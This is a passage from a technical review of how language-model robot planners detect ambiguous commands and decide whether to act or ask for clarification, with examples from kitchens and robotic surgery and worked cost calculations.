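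KnowNo needs help less often than a simpler rule that is equally accurate. In the office kitchen, the planner was right 62% of the time without help. With KnowNo, it was right 87% of the time and needed help with 67% of the tasks. A baseline that added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total was also right 87% of the time, but it needed help with 81% of the tasks.

### Tasks with several steps

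A long task needs a different calculation because each step depends on what the robot did before. A 90% guarantee for each of five steps would also be too weak, since the chance of getting all five right could be as low as 59% if the errors were independent.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example. They score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, and apply the resulting threshold at every step. A threshold low enough for the hardest step is low enough for the others too.

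They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. The plans were right in 76% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. The robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials, so the person could rarely leave it to work alone.

### Asking the same model many times

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, which many commercial models don't provide. *CLARA* avoids this by prompting the model for an action 15 times. Each time, it changes the worked examples in the prompt and shuffles the list of objects. The answers should vary more if the command is ambiguous than if it is clear.

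To measure the variation, CLARA converts the object names into vectors and averages the distances between the answers. Vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. In the paper's example, three attempts at "pick a block" produced a yellow, a red and a blue block. The distances were 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, for an average of about 2.2. CLARA sets its threshold so that 80% of a sample of clear commands fall below it, so it wrongly flags about a fifth of them as ambiguous.

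A high score shows only that something is wrong with the command, so CLARA next prompts the model to judge whether this robot could do the task. If it could, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and writes a question. Otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible. The same command can be classified differently for different robots. "He looks tired, can you help him?" is clear to a cooking robot with a coffee machine, infeasible for a cleaning robot and ambiguous for a massage robot.

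On a dataset of about 5,200 commands, CLARA with InstructGPT correctly classified 71% as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. Asking InstructGPT directly for the category gave the correct answer for 53%. With a real robot, CLARA classified 16 of 18 commands correctly.

The repeated-sampling method first separates clear commands from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unclear command scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard measures based on word probabilities did almost as well, at 0.86 to 0.87. The main advantage of repeated sampling is therefore that it works with models that don't provide those probabilities.

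CLARA can miss ambiguous commands and flag clear ones. When someone told a cooking robot to "Cook something delicious for me", the model's answers were too consistent to reach the threshold, so CLARA classified the command as clear. If the robot needs an object that it hasn't seen yet, the planner may be uncertain about where to look, and CLARA can mistake this for ambiguity in the command and ask the person to clarify.

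Distances between words also don't measure danger. Two vials labeled A and B would probably count as nearly the same answer, even if one held a lethal dose.

### Uncertainty grows with the conversation

Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023), in *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, compared models' uncertainty about instructions with whether people asked questions about them. They used recordings of a Minecraft game in which one person describes a structure and another builds it from blocks, sometimes stopping to ask a question. They trained models on the instructions that builders followed without asking. If uncertainty tracks ambiguity, the models should be less certain about the instructions that made builders ask.

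The difference was small. The best measures had an AUROC of 0.65 on one set of games and 0.63 on another.

The researchers then made clear instructions worse with one small edit each. The model's uncertainty rose in up to 95% of cases when the edit removed the color of the blocks, up to 88% when it removed their number, and up to 83% when it mentioned a structure of the wrong color. These figures are for the best of several measures, but they show that the models did react to missing information.

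The two results are compatible because a model's uncertainty varies widely even among clear instructions. Removing a color from an instruction raises the model's uncertainty, but the model may still be more uncertain about many clear instructions.

Much of this variation comes from the length of the input, which includes the conversation and a description of what the builder has made so far. The model performed about equally well on inputs of every length up to 250 tokens (words or parts of words), but its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, rose as the input got longer. A robot that asks a question whenever entropy passes a fixed threshold would therefore ask more and more questions during a long conversation, even if it had understood everything.

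A robot might do better by measuring how much its uncertainty changes when an instruction includes more detail. It could compare its uncertainty about "put the block in the tray" and "put the red block in the tray", and check whether adding the color made a large difference. Naszádi and colleagues did not test this kind of detector.

Averaging several models helped in a simple game. A model saw a yellow circle and a yellow triangle and received the message "yellow". The right response is to give each shape a probability of 50%, which scores 0.69 on the study's error measure. A single model scored 1.71 because it was often confident about one shape, even though the message fit both equally. The average of ten separately trained models scored 0.71, close to ideal, but the robot has to run all ten.

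### Uncertainty about objects inside a VLA

A VLA usually produces movements without listing its options, so it has no letters to compare. Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, built a signal into the model itself. A planner first shortens the command to a goal such as "grasp red block". Another part of the system lists the objects in the scene, and a third gives each object a weight according to how well it matches the goal. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and their entropy is

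H = −Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ.

The entropy H is 0 when one object has all the weight and 0.69 when two blocks share it equally. When H is above a threshold, the robot asks for clarification instead of moving. The arm controller receives only the matched goal, not the original command, so individual words in the command can't trigger a learned behavior.

Darabi and Trivedi tested this on 2,400 commands, half of them ambiguous, in simulated scenes with three to six objects. The AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for OpenVLA, the model they started from. ProGAL-VLA asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous commands, and OpenVLA on 9%. Success on clear commands also rose, from 74% to 89%.

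These are large improvements for a type of model that normally starts moving without asking. But the team trained the system on commands of the same kind, and the ambiguous ones all involve objects that share a type or a color, such as "the block" or "the red one". The signal reflects only uncertainty about which object is meant, so if someone says "adjust the pillow" and there is one pillow, H will be close to 0 however many things "adjust" could mean. An object that the camera system overlooks gets no weight, so this method misses any ambiguity that object creates, as do the detectors that examine the scene.

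### Acting, asking or learning

A robot may also know what the person wants but be unable to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes this case from ambiguity.

The robot's control model proposes ten possible movements, and a second model predicts the result of each. A VLM describes these results, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The system adds "none of the above" as an option and uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. The robot acts if one description remains and asks for clarification if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to correct its movements by remote control and learns from the correction.

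Yuan and colleagues made two changes that help with ambiguity. First, the set must contain every suitable result, whereas KnowNo needs only one. For "move the cup to a bin", the correct answer in the calibration data includes both bins, and the score depends on the bin to which the model gave the lower probability. This makes lucky guesses like the one about the soda less common.

The second change deals with overconfidence. Before judging the results, the VLM lists what the person might mean and gives each meaning θ a probability. The system then calculates the probability of each result y as

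P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) P(θ | command), summed over the meanings.

Suppose the command is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, a VLM tends to choose that hole with high confidence. If it first has to list the command's possible meanings, it might assign a 90% probability to the speaker being right-handed and 10% to the speaker being left-handed. None of the movements suits a left-handed speaker, so "none of the above" gets 10%.

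With this change, the sets reached the 85% target while the robot asked fewer unnecessary questions. Telling the VLM to reason step by step worked badly, often making the robot ask almost every time. On a real arm, calibrating the system and letting it ask questions improved success on ambiguous commands by about 15 percentage points over an earlier uncalibrated system. Learning from the person's corrections added about 15 more points. But each task had only 20 ambiguous trials, so each gain amounts to about three trials.

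### A test with paired kitchen commands

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether such methods detect ambiguity. It used 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands that differ by only a few words. In one pair, one command is to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug", and the other replaces this with "a mug", which is ambiguous because the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. The kitchens are described in text and contain about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's tests.

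The ambiguous commands fall into three groups. In 42% of pairs, the missing detail is a matter of preference, as with the mugs, and the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, the answer is common sense, such as using the toaster to toast bread. The other 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a plate that can go in the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues don't want the robot to ask in the last two groups, because a person wouldn't need to.

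A good method should therefore ask about the preference commands but not about the clear ones. None of the tested methods did this. The table shows how often some of them asked. LofreeCP is a conformal method that compares repeated answers instead of using the model's probabilities.

| Method | Language model | Asked about clear commands | Asked about preference commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% |
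| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | Llama 2 7B | 58% | 56% |
| KnowNo | Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% |

The last row is the paper's best result by this standard, but its gap is only two percentage points, so the method works about as well as chance. Asking the models to label their own answers "certain" or "uncertain" didn't help either, since none of them asked a question with this method.

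Ivanova and colleagues explain the zeros by overconfidence. The GPT models gave so much probability to their first choice that no other option survived.

Some of the numbers are hard to believe, though. The team calibrated the methods to keep the right option 80% of the time, but for clear commands, KnowNo's sets contained only 28% of the expected keywords with GPT-3.5 and 9% with GPT-4. Keywords are an imperfect measure, because "an option not listed here" contains none even when it is the right answer. Even so, either the planners rarely wrote a good option or something went wrong in the calibration.

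The paper also reports that, with GPT-3.5, KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous command than for its clear partner 27% of the time, which is impossible if KnowNo never kept more than one option.

When the team ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on 300 of its original tasks, it succeeded 79% of the time, in line with the target, and asked for help in 80% to 85% of cases. The method seems to work as promised on simple scenes, but it asks many questions. *AmbiK* is better evidence that KnowNo struggles with complicated kitchens than that conformal prediction is flawed. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

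### Does confidence track ambiguity?

Ambiguity affects a model's uncertainty, as the edited Minecraft instructions show. But so many other things also affect it that a high or low value is weak evidence of whether a particular command is ambiguous.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) used six measures of uncertainty to predict when language models would answer questions wrongly. The measures worked better on questions with one plausible answer than on those with several. Adding a separate label for ambiguity improved the predictions, which suggests that the uncertainty scores alone did not distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model couldn't answer.

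Better uncertainty measures might fix this problem. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) presents a method that attributes uncertainty to the input. Across several models, including GPT-5.4-mini, the method generally separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than older methods did. The tests used written questions, with no scene or robot.

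The cause of a planner's uncertainty often doesn't matter. If the planner assigns a 50% probability to each of two vials, the robot should not pick one up, whether the command is ambiguous or the planner doesn't know which drug the operation requires. In the second case, asking a question would count as a false alarm for an ambiguity detector, but it may still prevent an accident.

A model's uncertainty is a good reason to stop the robot, but its confidence doesn't justify letting the robot proceed. For example, with a GPT planner, KnowNo asked for clarification on 0% of the preference commands in *AmbiK*. Once the robot has stopped, the cause of the uncertainty determines whether the robot should look again or ask.

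For dangerous tasks, it therefore makes sense to check both the model's uncertainty and the scene, and to stop the robot if either check finds a problem. This would catch some ambiguous commands that one check alone would miss, but the robot would also stop for false alarms from either check.

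## Ambiguous commands to surgical robots

Researchers have studied misunderstandings in operating rooms for more than twenty years. Most of this work is about people talking to each other, since surgical robots that take free-form spoken commands still seem to be mostly laboratory prototypes.

### Miscommunication in human teams

In *Communication failures in the operating room* (Lingard, Espin and colleagues, 2004), observers spent 90 hours watching 48 operations and recorded 421 exchanges about the procedure. They counted an exchange as a failure if something was wrong with its timing, content, purpose or participants. For example, a surgeon asking about antibiotics an hour too late was a failure, as was the team discussing how to position the patient without a surgeon present. By this standard, 129 exchanges (31%) failed.

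Ambiguous wording was not one of the categories. In the closest example, a surgeon asked for a "wishbone", but the one available was not the one he wanted. He and the nurse had discussed the same equipment problem before, so the problem was more the supply of equipment than the wording of the request.

About 64% of the failures had no immediate effect that the observers could see. Most of the others caused extra work, tension or delay, and one led to a procedural error. In *Deconstructing intraoperative communication failures*, a study of six filmed operations, 81% of failures caused extra discussion or work. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers define a failure and its effects.

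In robotic surgery, the surgeon usually sits at a console 2 to 5 meters from the patient, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. In 78 robotic operations described in *Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room* (Sutkin, Steele and Brommelsiek, 2024), observers recorded 687 disrupted exchanges, or 3.2 an hour. About a fifth happened at a critical moment. Almost 95% delayed the operation, and the disruptions also led to near misses.

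The most common cause was that someone was busy with another task (66%), followed by loud noise (11%) and overlapping conversations (4%). A poster by Teano, Refaat and colleagues, *Speech Communication Interference in the Operating Room*, describes one case from this research. A senior surgeon told a trainee at the console to "Hold there for a moment", but the room was noisy and the trainee kept operating. The senior surgeon had to repeat the message, and a technician finally relayed it. An ambiguity detector would not have helped, because the command was clear but the trainee didn't hear it.

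These studies show that miscommunication is common in operating rooms, but not how often ambiguous wording causes it or how much harm results.

### How ambiguous is surgical speech?

Linguists have studied the wording of commands more directly. The University of Kansas' *Research aims to stop fuzzy phrasing, medical errors in surgery* (2021) describes a review of six filmed operations, which found 131 inexact phrases that could have led to an error. One of its examples of unclear language is "Take this over there." Mahadev, Bachar and colleagues (2023), in *Take a little off the top here*, find that the command "Take a little bit off the top here" leaves three things unclear: how much "a little bit" is, which side "the top" is, and where "here" is.

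In *Semantic Analysis of Ambiguous Verbal Instruction In Robotic Surgery*, Yanamala, Huang and colleagues counted about 19 potentially ambiguous expressions a minute in four robotic hernia repairs. But most uses of words like "this" and "it" are clear in context, so counting them greatly overstates the problem.

In *Ambiguity in robotic surgical instruction*, Brian, Sterponi and colleagues (2025) studied four instructors teaching simulated robotic surgery. They divided the teaching into 206 episodes, each on one topic, and found 964 potentially ambiguous expressions, such as "Pull right here". In 53% of the episodes, the instructor used such an expression without pointing or drawing on the screen to clarify it. The learner was an actor making scripted mistakes, so the study can't show how often a real trainee would have misunderstood.

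The best evidence of actual misunderstanding comes from *Right Into the Center* (2024). Six senior surgeons and six trainees watched recordings of operations and separately explained what directional words such as "up" and "left" meant. The seniors and trainees disagreed in 9 of 26 examples. "Up", for instance, could mean toward the front of the body, toward the head or to the right. The researchers picked these examples because they looked ambiguous, so disagreement is probably much less common in surgical speech as a whole. Still, these people had medical training and were watching the same recordings, and a robot would have less information to work from.

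### Why colleagues understand "cut"

The command "cut" doesn't specify which tool to use or what to cut. An experienced assistant can see who is holding the scissors and knows which step comes next and which structures nobody should touch, but a robot that receives only the word has none of this information.

"Retract" can mean holding tissue out of the way or pulling an instrument back. A human assistant who hears it while helping to expose the gallbladder knows to hold the tissue aside. But a robot might have a skill named "retract" that withdraws its arm, which could tear the tissue if the gripper is still holding it.

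"A little more left" is harder still. The patient's left may be on the right of the screen, and moving the camera left shifts the picture right. The command also gives no distance. A human assistant can move slowly until the surgeon says "stop", but a robot that turns the command into a single movement has to choose the distance before it starts.

Colleagues also ask when they are unsure. In *Teaching and learning robotic surgery at the dual console*, a surgeon asks a trainee for "an additional simple stitch" on "the white part". The trainee knows that the white part is a cauterized area of bowel and why it needs a stitch, but she asks whether to do it now and what kind of stitch to use. She also points with the robot's graspers to check the location.

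Ambiguous instructions are harder to detect in robotic surgery, even for people. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that the lack of eye contact and other nonverbal cues hinders communication. *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room* (Simonson, Corpin and Steele, 2025) reports that surgeons in 75 robotic operations often leaned out of the console to clarify a message.

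It can also be unclear whom the surgeon is addressing, a problem that *RAS-NOTECHS* lists among the challenges of robotic surgery. A robot that hears "cut" therefore has to work out whether the command is meant for it.

### Newer voice systems

*Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the last problem by having the surgeon say "davinci" before each command. The system shows patient records, CT scans and 3D models over the surgical video but does not move instruments. When a command such as "zoom in" could apply to either the CT scan or the 3D model, a language model chooses between them based on the last three commands.

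The system correctly carried out 95.8% of 240 test commands, counting those that the speaker had to repeat. But it also accepted 3 of 15 requests that it could not fulfill. For example, it treated a question about whether the patient's vital signs were stable as a valid request, although it had no such data. Choosing the most likely meaning is reasonable when the system controls a display, because the surgeon can see and correct a mistake, but it would be much riskier if the system controlled scissors.

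*A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (Zhou, 2026) presents a prototype for controlling equipment such as lights, operating tables and electrosurgical units, which cut or seal tissue with electric current. The system starts a task while its language model is still writing the spoken reply, which reduces the delay by about 30% according to Zhou's theoretical estimate. Starting early also means that a device may already have changed by the time the surgeon hears how the system understood the command.

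Zhou describes no step for asking about an ambiguous command. The program that detects whether someone has finished speaking classifies speech as either a medical command or chatter and noise. Zhou leaves out the usual third category, incomplete speech, because it is subjective. An unfinished command must therefore be classified as one of the other two, and if the system treats it as complete, it might miss words that would have made the command clear.

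### A detector for surgical commands

Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, propose checking the command before the robot moves. The system uses one language model with five different prompts, which the researchers call evaluators. Each gives the command a score from 0 (completely clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous):

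- The chain-of-thought evaluator works step by step. It identifies the verb, instruments and target, breaks the task into robot actions, and lists missing information and possible interpretations.
- The linguistic evaluator looks for words with several meanings, unclear grammar and pronouns such as "it".
- The contextual evaluator checks whether the command depends on unstated details of the situation.
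- The procedural evaluator looks for missing steps and vague amounts such as "slightly".
- The critical safety evaluator looks for ambiguities that could injure the patient or lead to misuse of an instrument.

The system then calculates the mean of the five scores, μ, and their sample variance, σ², which is high when the evaluators disagree. It compares these with 40 calibration commands that people have labeled as ambiguous or non-ambiguous. For each class δ, it calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the new command would be in that class:

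NC_δ = |μ − μ_δ| + βσ².

Here μ_δ is the average score of the calibration commands in the class, and β is the weight given to disagreement. The researchers chose β = 0.5.

The next step converts each nonconformity score into a p-value. If a class has n calibration commands and k of them have a nonconformity score at least as high as the new command's, then

p_δ = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means that the command would be unusual for that class. If only one class has a p-value above the researchers' cutoff of 0.1, the command gets that class's label. If both do, or neither does, the command is labeled "uncertain". The robot can ask for clarification when the label is "ambiguous" or "uncertain", and another language model writes a short message such as "Specify the location of the tissue to be cut".

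### One command through the formulas

Suppose a surgeon says, "Move the endoscope a little more left," and the five evaluators give the command scores of 7, 6, 8, 8 and 6. The mean is 7 and the variance is 1. Suppose also that there are 20 ambiguous calibration commands, with an average score of 6.5, and 20 non-ambiguous ones, with an average score of 2.5.

| | Ambiguous | Non-ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
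| Distance from the class average | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Half the variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nonconformity score | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Calibration commands scoring at least as high | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| p-value | 14/21 = 0.67 | 1/21 = 0.05 |

Only the ambiguous class has a p-value above 0.1, so the system classifies the command as ambiguous, and the robot asks how far and in which direction to move.

The variance matters when one evaluator disagrees with the rest. Suppose four evaluators give a command a score of 1 and the safety evaluator gives it 9. The mean is only 2.6, which on its own would make the command look clear and hide the safety warning. But the variance is 12.8, which adds 6.4 to both nonconformity scores. The command would probably be unusual for both classes, so the verdict would be "uncertain" and the robot would ask.

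Under this formula, the system may also call a command "uncertain" because it is unusually clear. A command that all five evaluators score 0 is still 2.5 points away from the average non-ambiguous command. Treating a non-ambiguous command's score as unusual only when it is above the class average would fix this.

### What 40 commands can show

Davila and colleagues tested the system with two fairly small open models on 20 ambiguous and 20 unambiguous commands. It classified 33 of the 40 correctly (82.5%) with Gemma 3 12B and 28 (70%) with Llama 3.2 11B.

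The test used so few commands that the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 68% to 91% for Gemma and from about 55% to 82% for Llama. It also doesn't firmly establish that Gemma is better. Even if the five extra commands Gemma got right were the only ones on which the models differed, two equally good models would produce a 5–0 split in favor of one or the other one time in 16.

The results for each type of ambiguity rest on only five commands:

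| Commands classified correctly | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic ambiguity | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Contextual ambiguity | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Procedural ambiguity | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Critical safety ambiguity | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All ambiguous commands, adding the rows above | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All ambiguous commands, as the paper reports | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Both models missed two of the five safety-critical ambiguities. With only five cases, the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 23% to 88%, so the true rate could be very good or very poor.

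The last two rows of the table should match, and the paper's precision and accuracy figures for each type suggest why they don't. Those figures imply that Llama got 16 of the 20 non-ambiguous commands right and Gemma got 17, but the paper reports these totals for the ambiguous commands. The two classes appear to have been swapped. The overall accuracy is the same either way, but Llama may have missed 8 of the 20 ambiguous commands instead of 4.

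The paper also does not state whether the 40 test commands were different from the 40 calibration commands. If they were the same, the results would be weak evidence of performance on new commands.

The paper's formulas and results suggest that the calibration and test sets were different. The system can label an ambiguous command "non-ambiguous" only if the p-value for the ambiguous class is 0.1 or less. If the command were itself one of the 20 ambiguous calibration commands, this could happen only if it had the highest nonconformity score of the 20. Testing on the calibration set would therefore produce at most one such error, but the system missed at least three ambiguous commands with either model. This isn't proof, because the paper doesn't explain how it scored "uncertain" verdicts, and some of the misses may have been "uncertain" verdicts.

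Testing each class separately has an advantage over KnowNo, whose guarantee is an average over all commands. If new ambiguous commands resemble the calibration ones, the system should wrongly clear no more than about 10% of them on average. The guarantee is only approximate because the researchers calculate the class averages from the same commands they use for the p-values. Gemma missed 15% or 20% of the ambiguous commands, depending on which totals are right. In such a small sample, that is compatible with a true rate of 10%, but it doesn't show that the system achieves it.

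### Adding the endoscope image

The first detector has no view of the operation, which Davila and colleagues suggest is why contextual and safety-critical ambiguities were harder to detect. Their follow-up, *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025), describes a system that also uses the endoscope image and tries to infer what the surgeon means before asking for clarification.

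An object detector finds the tools and anatomy in the image, and a vision-language model describes them, for example "grasper is present and holding tissue". A language model then uses a table of what each tool can do, for example that a cutter can cut tissue. If the surgeon says "cut" and the image shows a grasper and a pair of scissors, the system can infer that the surgeon wants the scissors.

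The language model also gives yes-or-no answers on whether a tool is missing, whether the action is invalid and whether the target is unclear. The system converts these answers into a nonconformity score and calculates two p-values, much as before. It allows the command only if the p-value is above 0.1 for the non-ambiguous class but not for the ambiguous class. The three answers have only eight possible combinations, so this score is much coarser than the earlier one.

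The researchers paired 180 scenes from recorded gallbladder removals with spoken-style requests. They tested the system on 60 requests whose wording was ambiguous but which a person could resolve from the image. The system resolved 35 of them (58%), failed to resolve 9 (15%) and flagged 16 as uncertain (27%). It resolved 75% of those where the ambiguity was about which tools were present.

In a real operation, the system would presumably have asked about the other 25 requests, even though the image contained the answer. This would be safe but slow, and a surgeon who has to answer an unnecessary question after two out of five such requests might soon go back to asking a nurse.

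A more serious concern is that none of the three outcomes covers a request that the system confidently misinterprets. This may never have happened, but the paper doesn't report whether it did. It would be the most dangerous kind of error, because the robot would act without asking.

The test also left out requests that the image cannot resolve. The researchers used those for calibration, along with the clear requests. The results therefore don't show how often the system would act on a truly ambiguous command, which is the main thing a hospital would want to know. The calibration guarantee doesn't clearly apply to the 60 test requests, since they were of a different kind from the calibration requests.

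An image often cannot show what the surgeon intends. Two ducts may be in view during a gallbladder removal, and cutting the wrong one can cause a serious injury. According to the table, scissors can cut tissue, but that applies to both ducts, so this doesn't identify which one to cut. The image also can't show what distance the surgeon means by "a little".

Nobody used the system in a live operation, where smoke or blood may block the camera and the surgeon may change the plan. The researchers list real-time performance as future work.

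### Rules for spoken commands

General medical device rules require manufacturers to identify and reduce foreseeable hazards, which clearly include misread commands. But this general duty doesn't specify what a robot should do when a surgeon says "a little more left".

Advice for human teams is more specific. *Right Into the Center* recommends replacing "little more anterior" with "1 centimeter anterior". Brian and colleagues suggest that instructors and trainees agree before an operation that all directions refer to the patient's body. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* recommends a briefing before every robotic operation and closed-loop confirmation, in which the listener confirms each message.

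A surgical robot could adopt the same conventions. For example, it could interpret "left" as the patient's left by default and refuse to move a cutting tool without a named target. This would remove some ambiguities before a detector had to find them.

Precise commands take effort. As Brian and colleagues point out, saying and following "move two centimeters anteriorly and one centimeter to the patient's left" may be harder than drawing and following an arrow on the screen. Pointing may be a better way for the surgeon to give directions.

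## When to act, ask or refuse

A detector estimates whether a command is ambiguous, but the robot still has to decide what to do, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be. A robot that is 95% sure which cup someone wants should usually just fetch it, but it should ask if it is equally sure which vial a surgeon wants, because the wrong vial could harm the patient.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a command is clear. Suppose that acting on a wrong reading costs L and a needless question costs q. To keep the calculation simple, assume that a robot that acts on an ambiguous command always gets it wrong, and that asking about an ambiguous command costs nothing because the question was necessary. The expected cost is then (1 − p)L for acting and pq for asking. Acting is cheaper when

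(1 − p)L < pq,

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + q).

Suppose a needless question carries a penalty of 1 and a misplaced cup a penalty of 5. The robot should act if the probability that the command is clear is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If handing over the wrong vial carries a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. These penalties are invented. The wrong vial could kill a patient, which is far worse than a thousand needless questions, so the real threshold would be higher.

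The thresholds depend much less on the assumptions than on the stakes. A robot that guesses between two vials is right half the time, which halves the average loss from acting on an ambiguous command and lowers the threshold to 0.998. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies a penalty to every question, including the necessary ones. Acting then has the lower average loss when p > 1 − q/L, which gives a threshold of 0.80 for the cup and still 0.999 for the vial.

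*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives thresholds of this kind for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Each of the three options has one value if the person wants help and another if they don't, so its expected value plotted against that probability is a straight line. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, opened the calendar above the upper one, and asked in between.

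The thresholds can change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the program should then require a higher probability before it acts. For a robot that has received a command, refusing is the equivalent of doing nothing.

### When few commands are ambiguous

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 commands are ambiguous. A detector catches 85% of the ambiguous ones and raises false alarms on 20% of the clear ones, the rates that Davila and colleagues report for the better of their two surgical models. On average, it would produce these results:

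| | Ambiguous | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42.5 | 190 | 232.5 |
| Passed | 7.5 | 760 | 767.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The robot asks about 232 questions, of which only about 42 are necessary, so the detector's precision is 18%. It still acts on 7 or 8 ambiguous commands without asking. On the surgical test set, where half the commands were ambiguous, the detector had the same recall and false alarm rate but 81% precision. A detector that is precise on a balanced test set may therefore annoy people with unnecessary questions in ordinary use.

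Whether the detector is worth having depends on the costs. The next table uses the costs from the basic rule to compare the detector with two policies that don't need one.

| Policy | Total cost if errors cost 5 (cups) | Total cost if errors cost 1,000 (vials) |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 250 | 50,000 |
| Ask when the detector flags the command | 227.5 | 7,690 |
| Always ask | 950 | 950 |

For cups, the detector is barely better than always acting. If each necessary question also adds 1 unit of loss, the detector is worse than always acting, with a total loss of 270. For vials, it prevents most of the losses, but asking about every command results in one-eighth of the total loss.

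The commands the detector passes are clear 99.0% of the time, which is well above the cup's threshold of 0.83 but below the vial's 0.999. To reach 0.999 with the same false alarm rate, the detector would have to catch about 98.5% of the ambiguous commands. Ding and colleagues' 3D detector catches about 65%.

Showing that a detector had reached this level would also take a lot of testing. A tester would have to check about 3,000 passed commands, and find none ambiguous, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 passed commands is ambiguous. Davila and colleagues tested 40 commands in total.

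### What a question is worth

The basic rule treats every question as equally useful, but some answers wouldn't change what the robot does. Decision theorists measure a question by its value of information:

value = expected cost of acting now − expected cost of acting after the answer.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies this to AI agents that can ask for clarification. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question is worth the burden.

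The value of asking depends on the consequences of a mistake, not only on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose two identical clean cups are equally likely to be the one someone wants. The robot's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, but asking has no value because either cup will do. Now suppose the robot is 99% sure which of two vials a surgeon wants. The entropy is only 0.08 bits, but if choosing the wrong vial carries a penalty of 1,000 units, a reliable answer is worth 10 units because it removes a 1% chance of that penalty.

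The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal exceeds a scaled cost of interrupting. This rule accounts for the person's time but not for the harm a mistake could do. If that threshold were set between the two entropies above, the robot would ask about the cups but hand over the vial without asking.

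*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the value of a question before asking it. A language model lists what the person might mean and weights each possibility. It then simulates the person's answers and scores the action the system would take after each one. The system asks only if asking scores better than acting at once, given penalties that the user can set.

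In a test of household planning, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarification questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than a version that always asked. A language model simulated the users, and real people may answer less helpfully.

The researchers also tested the system on ambiguous written questions, in a version where users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Asking first often had no advantage over answering and accepting a correction. The basic rule gives a similar result when saying "no, the other one" takes the person as much effort as answering a question. In that case L = q, and the robot should act whenever the command is more likely to be clear than ambiguous. This makes sense for a robot handing someone a cup, but not for one giving an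 injection, which can't be corrected afterwards.

### When the answer may be wrong

People sometimes give vague or mistaken answers. Pathak and Krishna (2026) account for this when calculating whether a robot should ask, in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* They simulated a robot arm that had failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and had to choose between acting on its own diagnosis and asking a person what went wrong.

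A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 including the later correct repair, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, which is right with probability p. The expected costs are:

- Acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p
- Asking: 3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

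Acting and asking have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because the expected loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the person always answered correctly, the threshold would be 0.70, so a robot should ask less often when answers are unreliable.

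The threshold falls as questions become more expensive:

| Cost of a question | Ask if the robot's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
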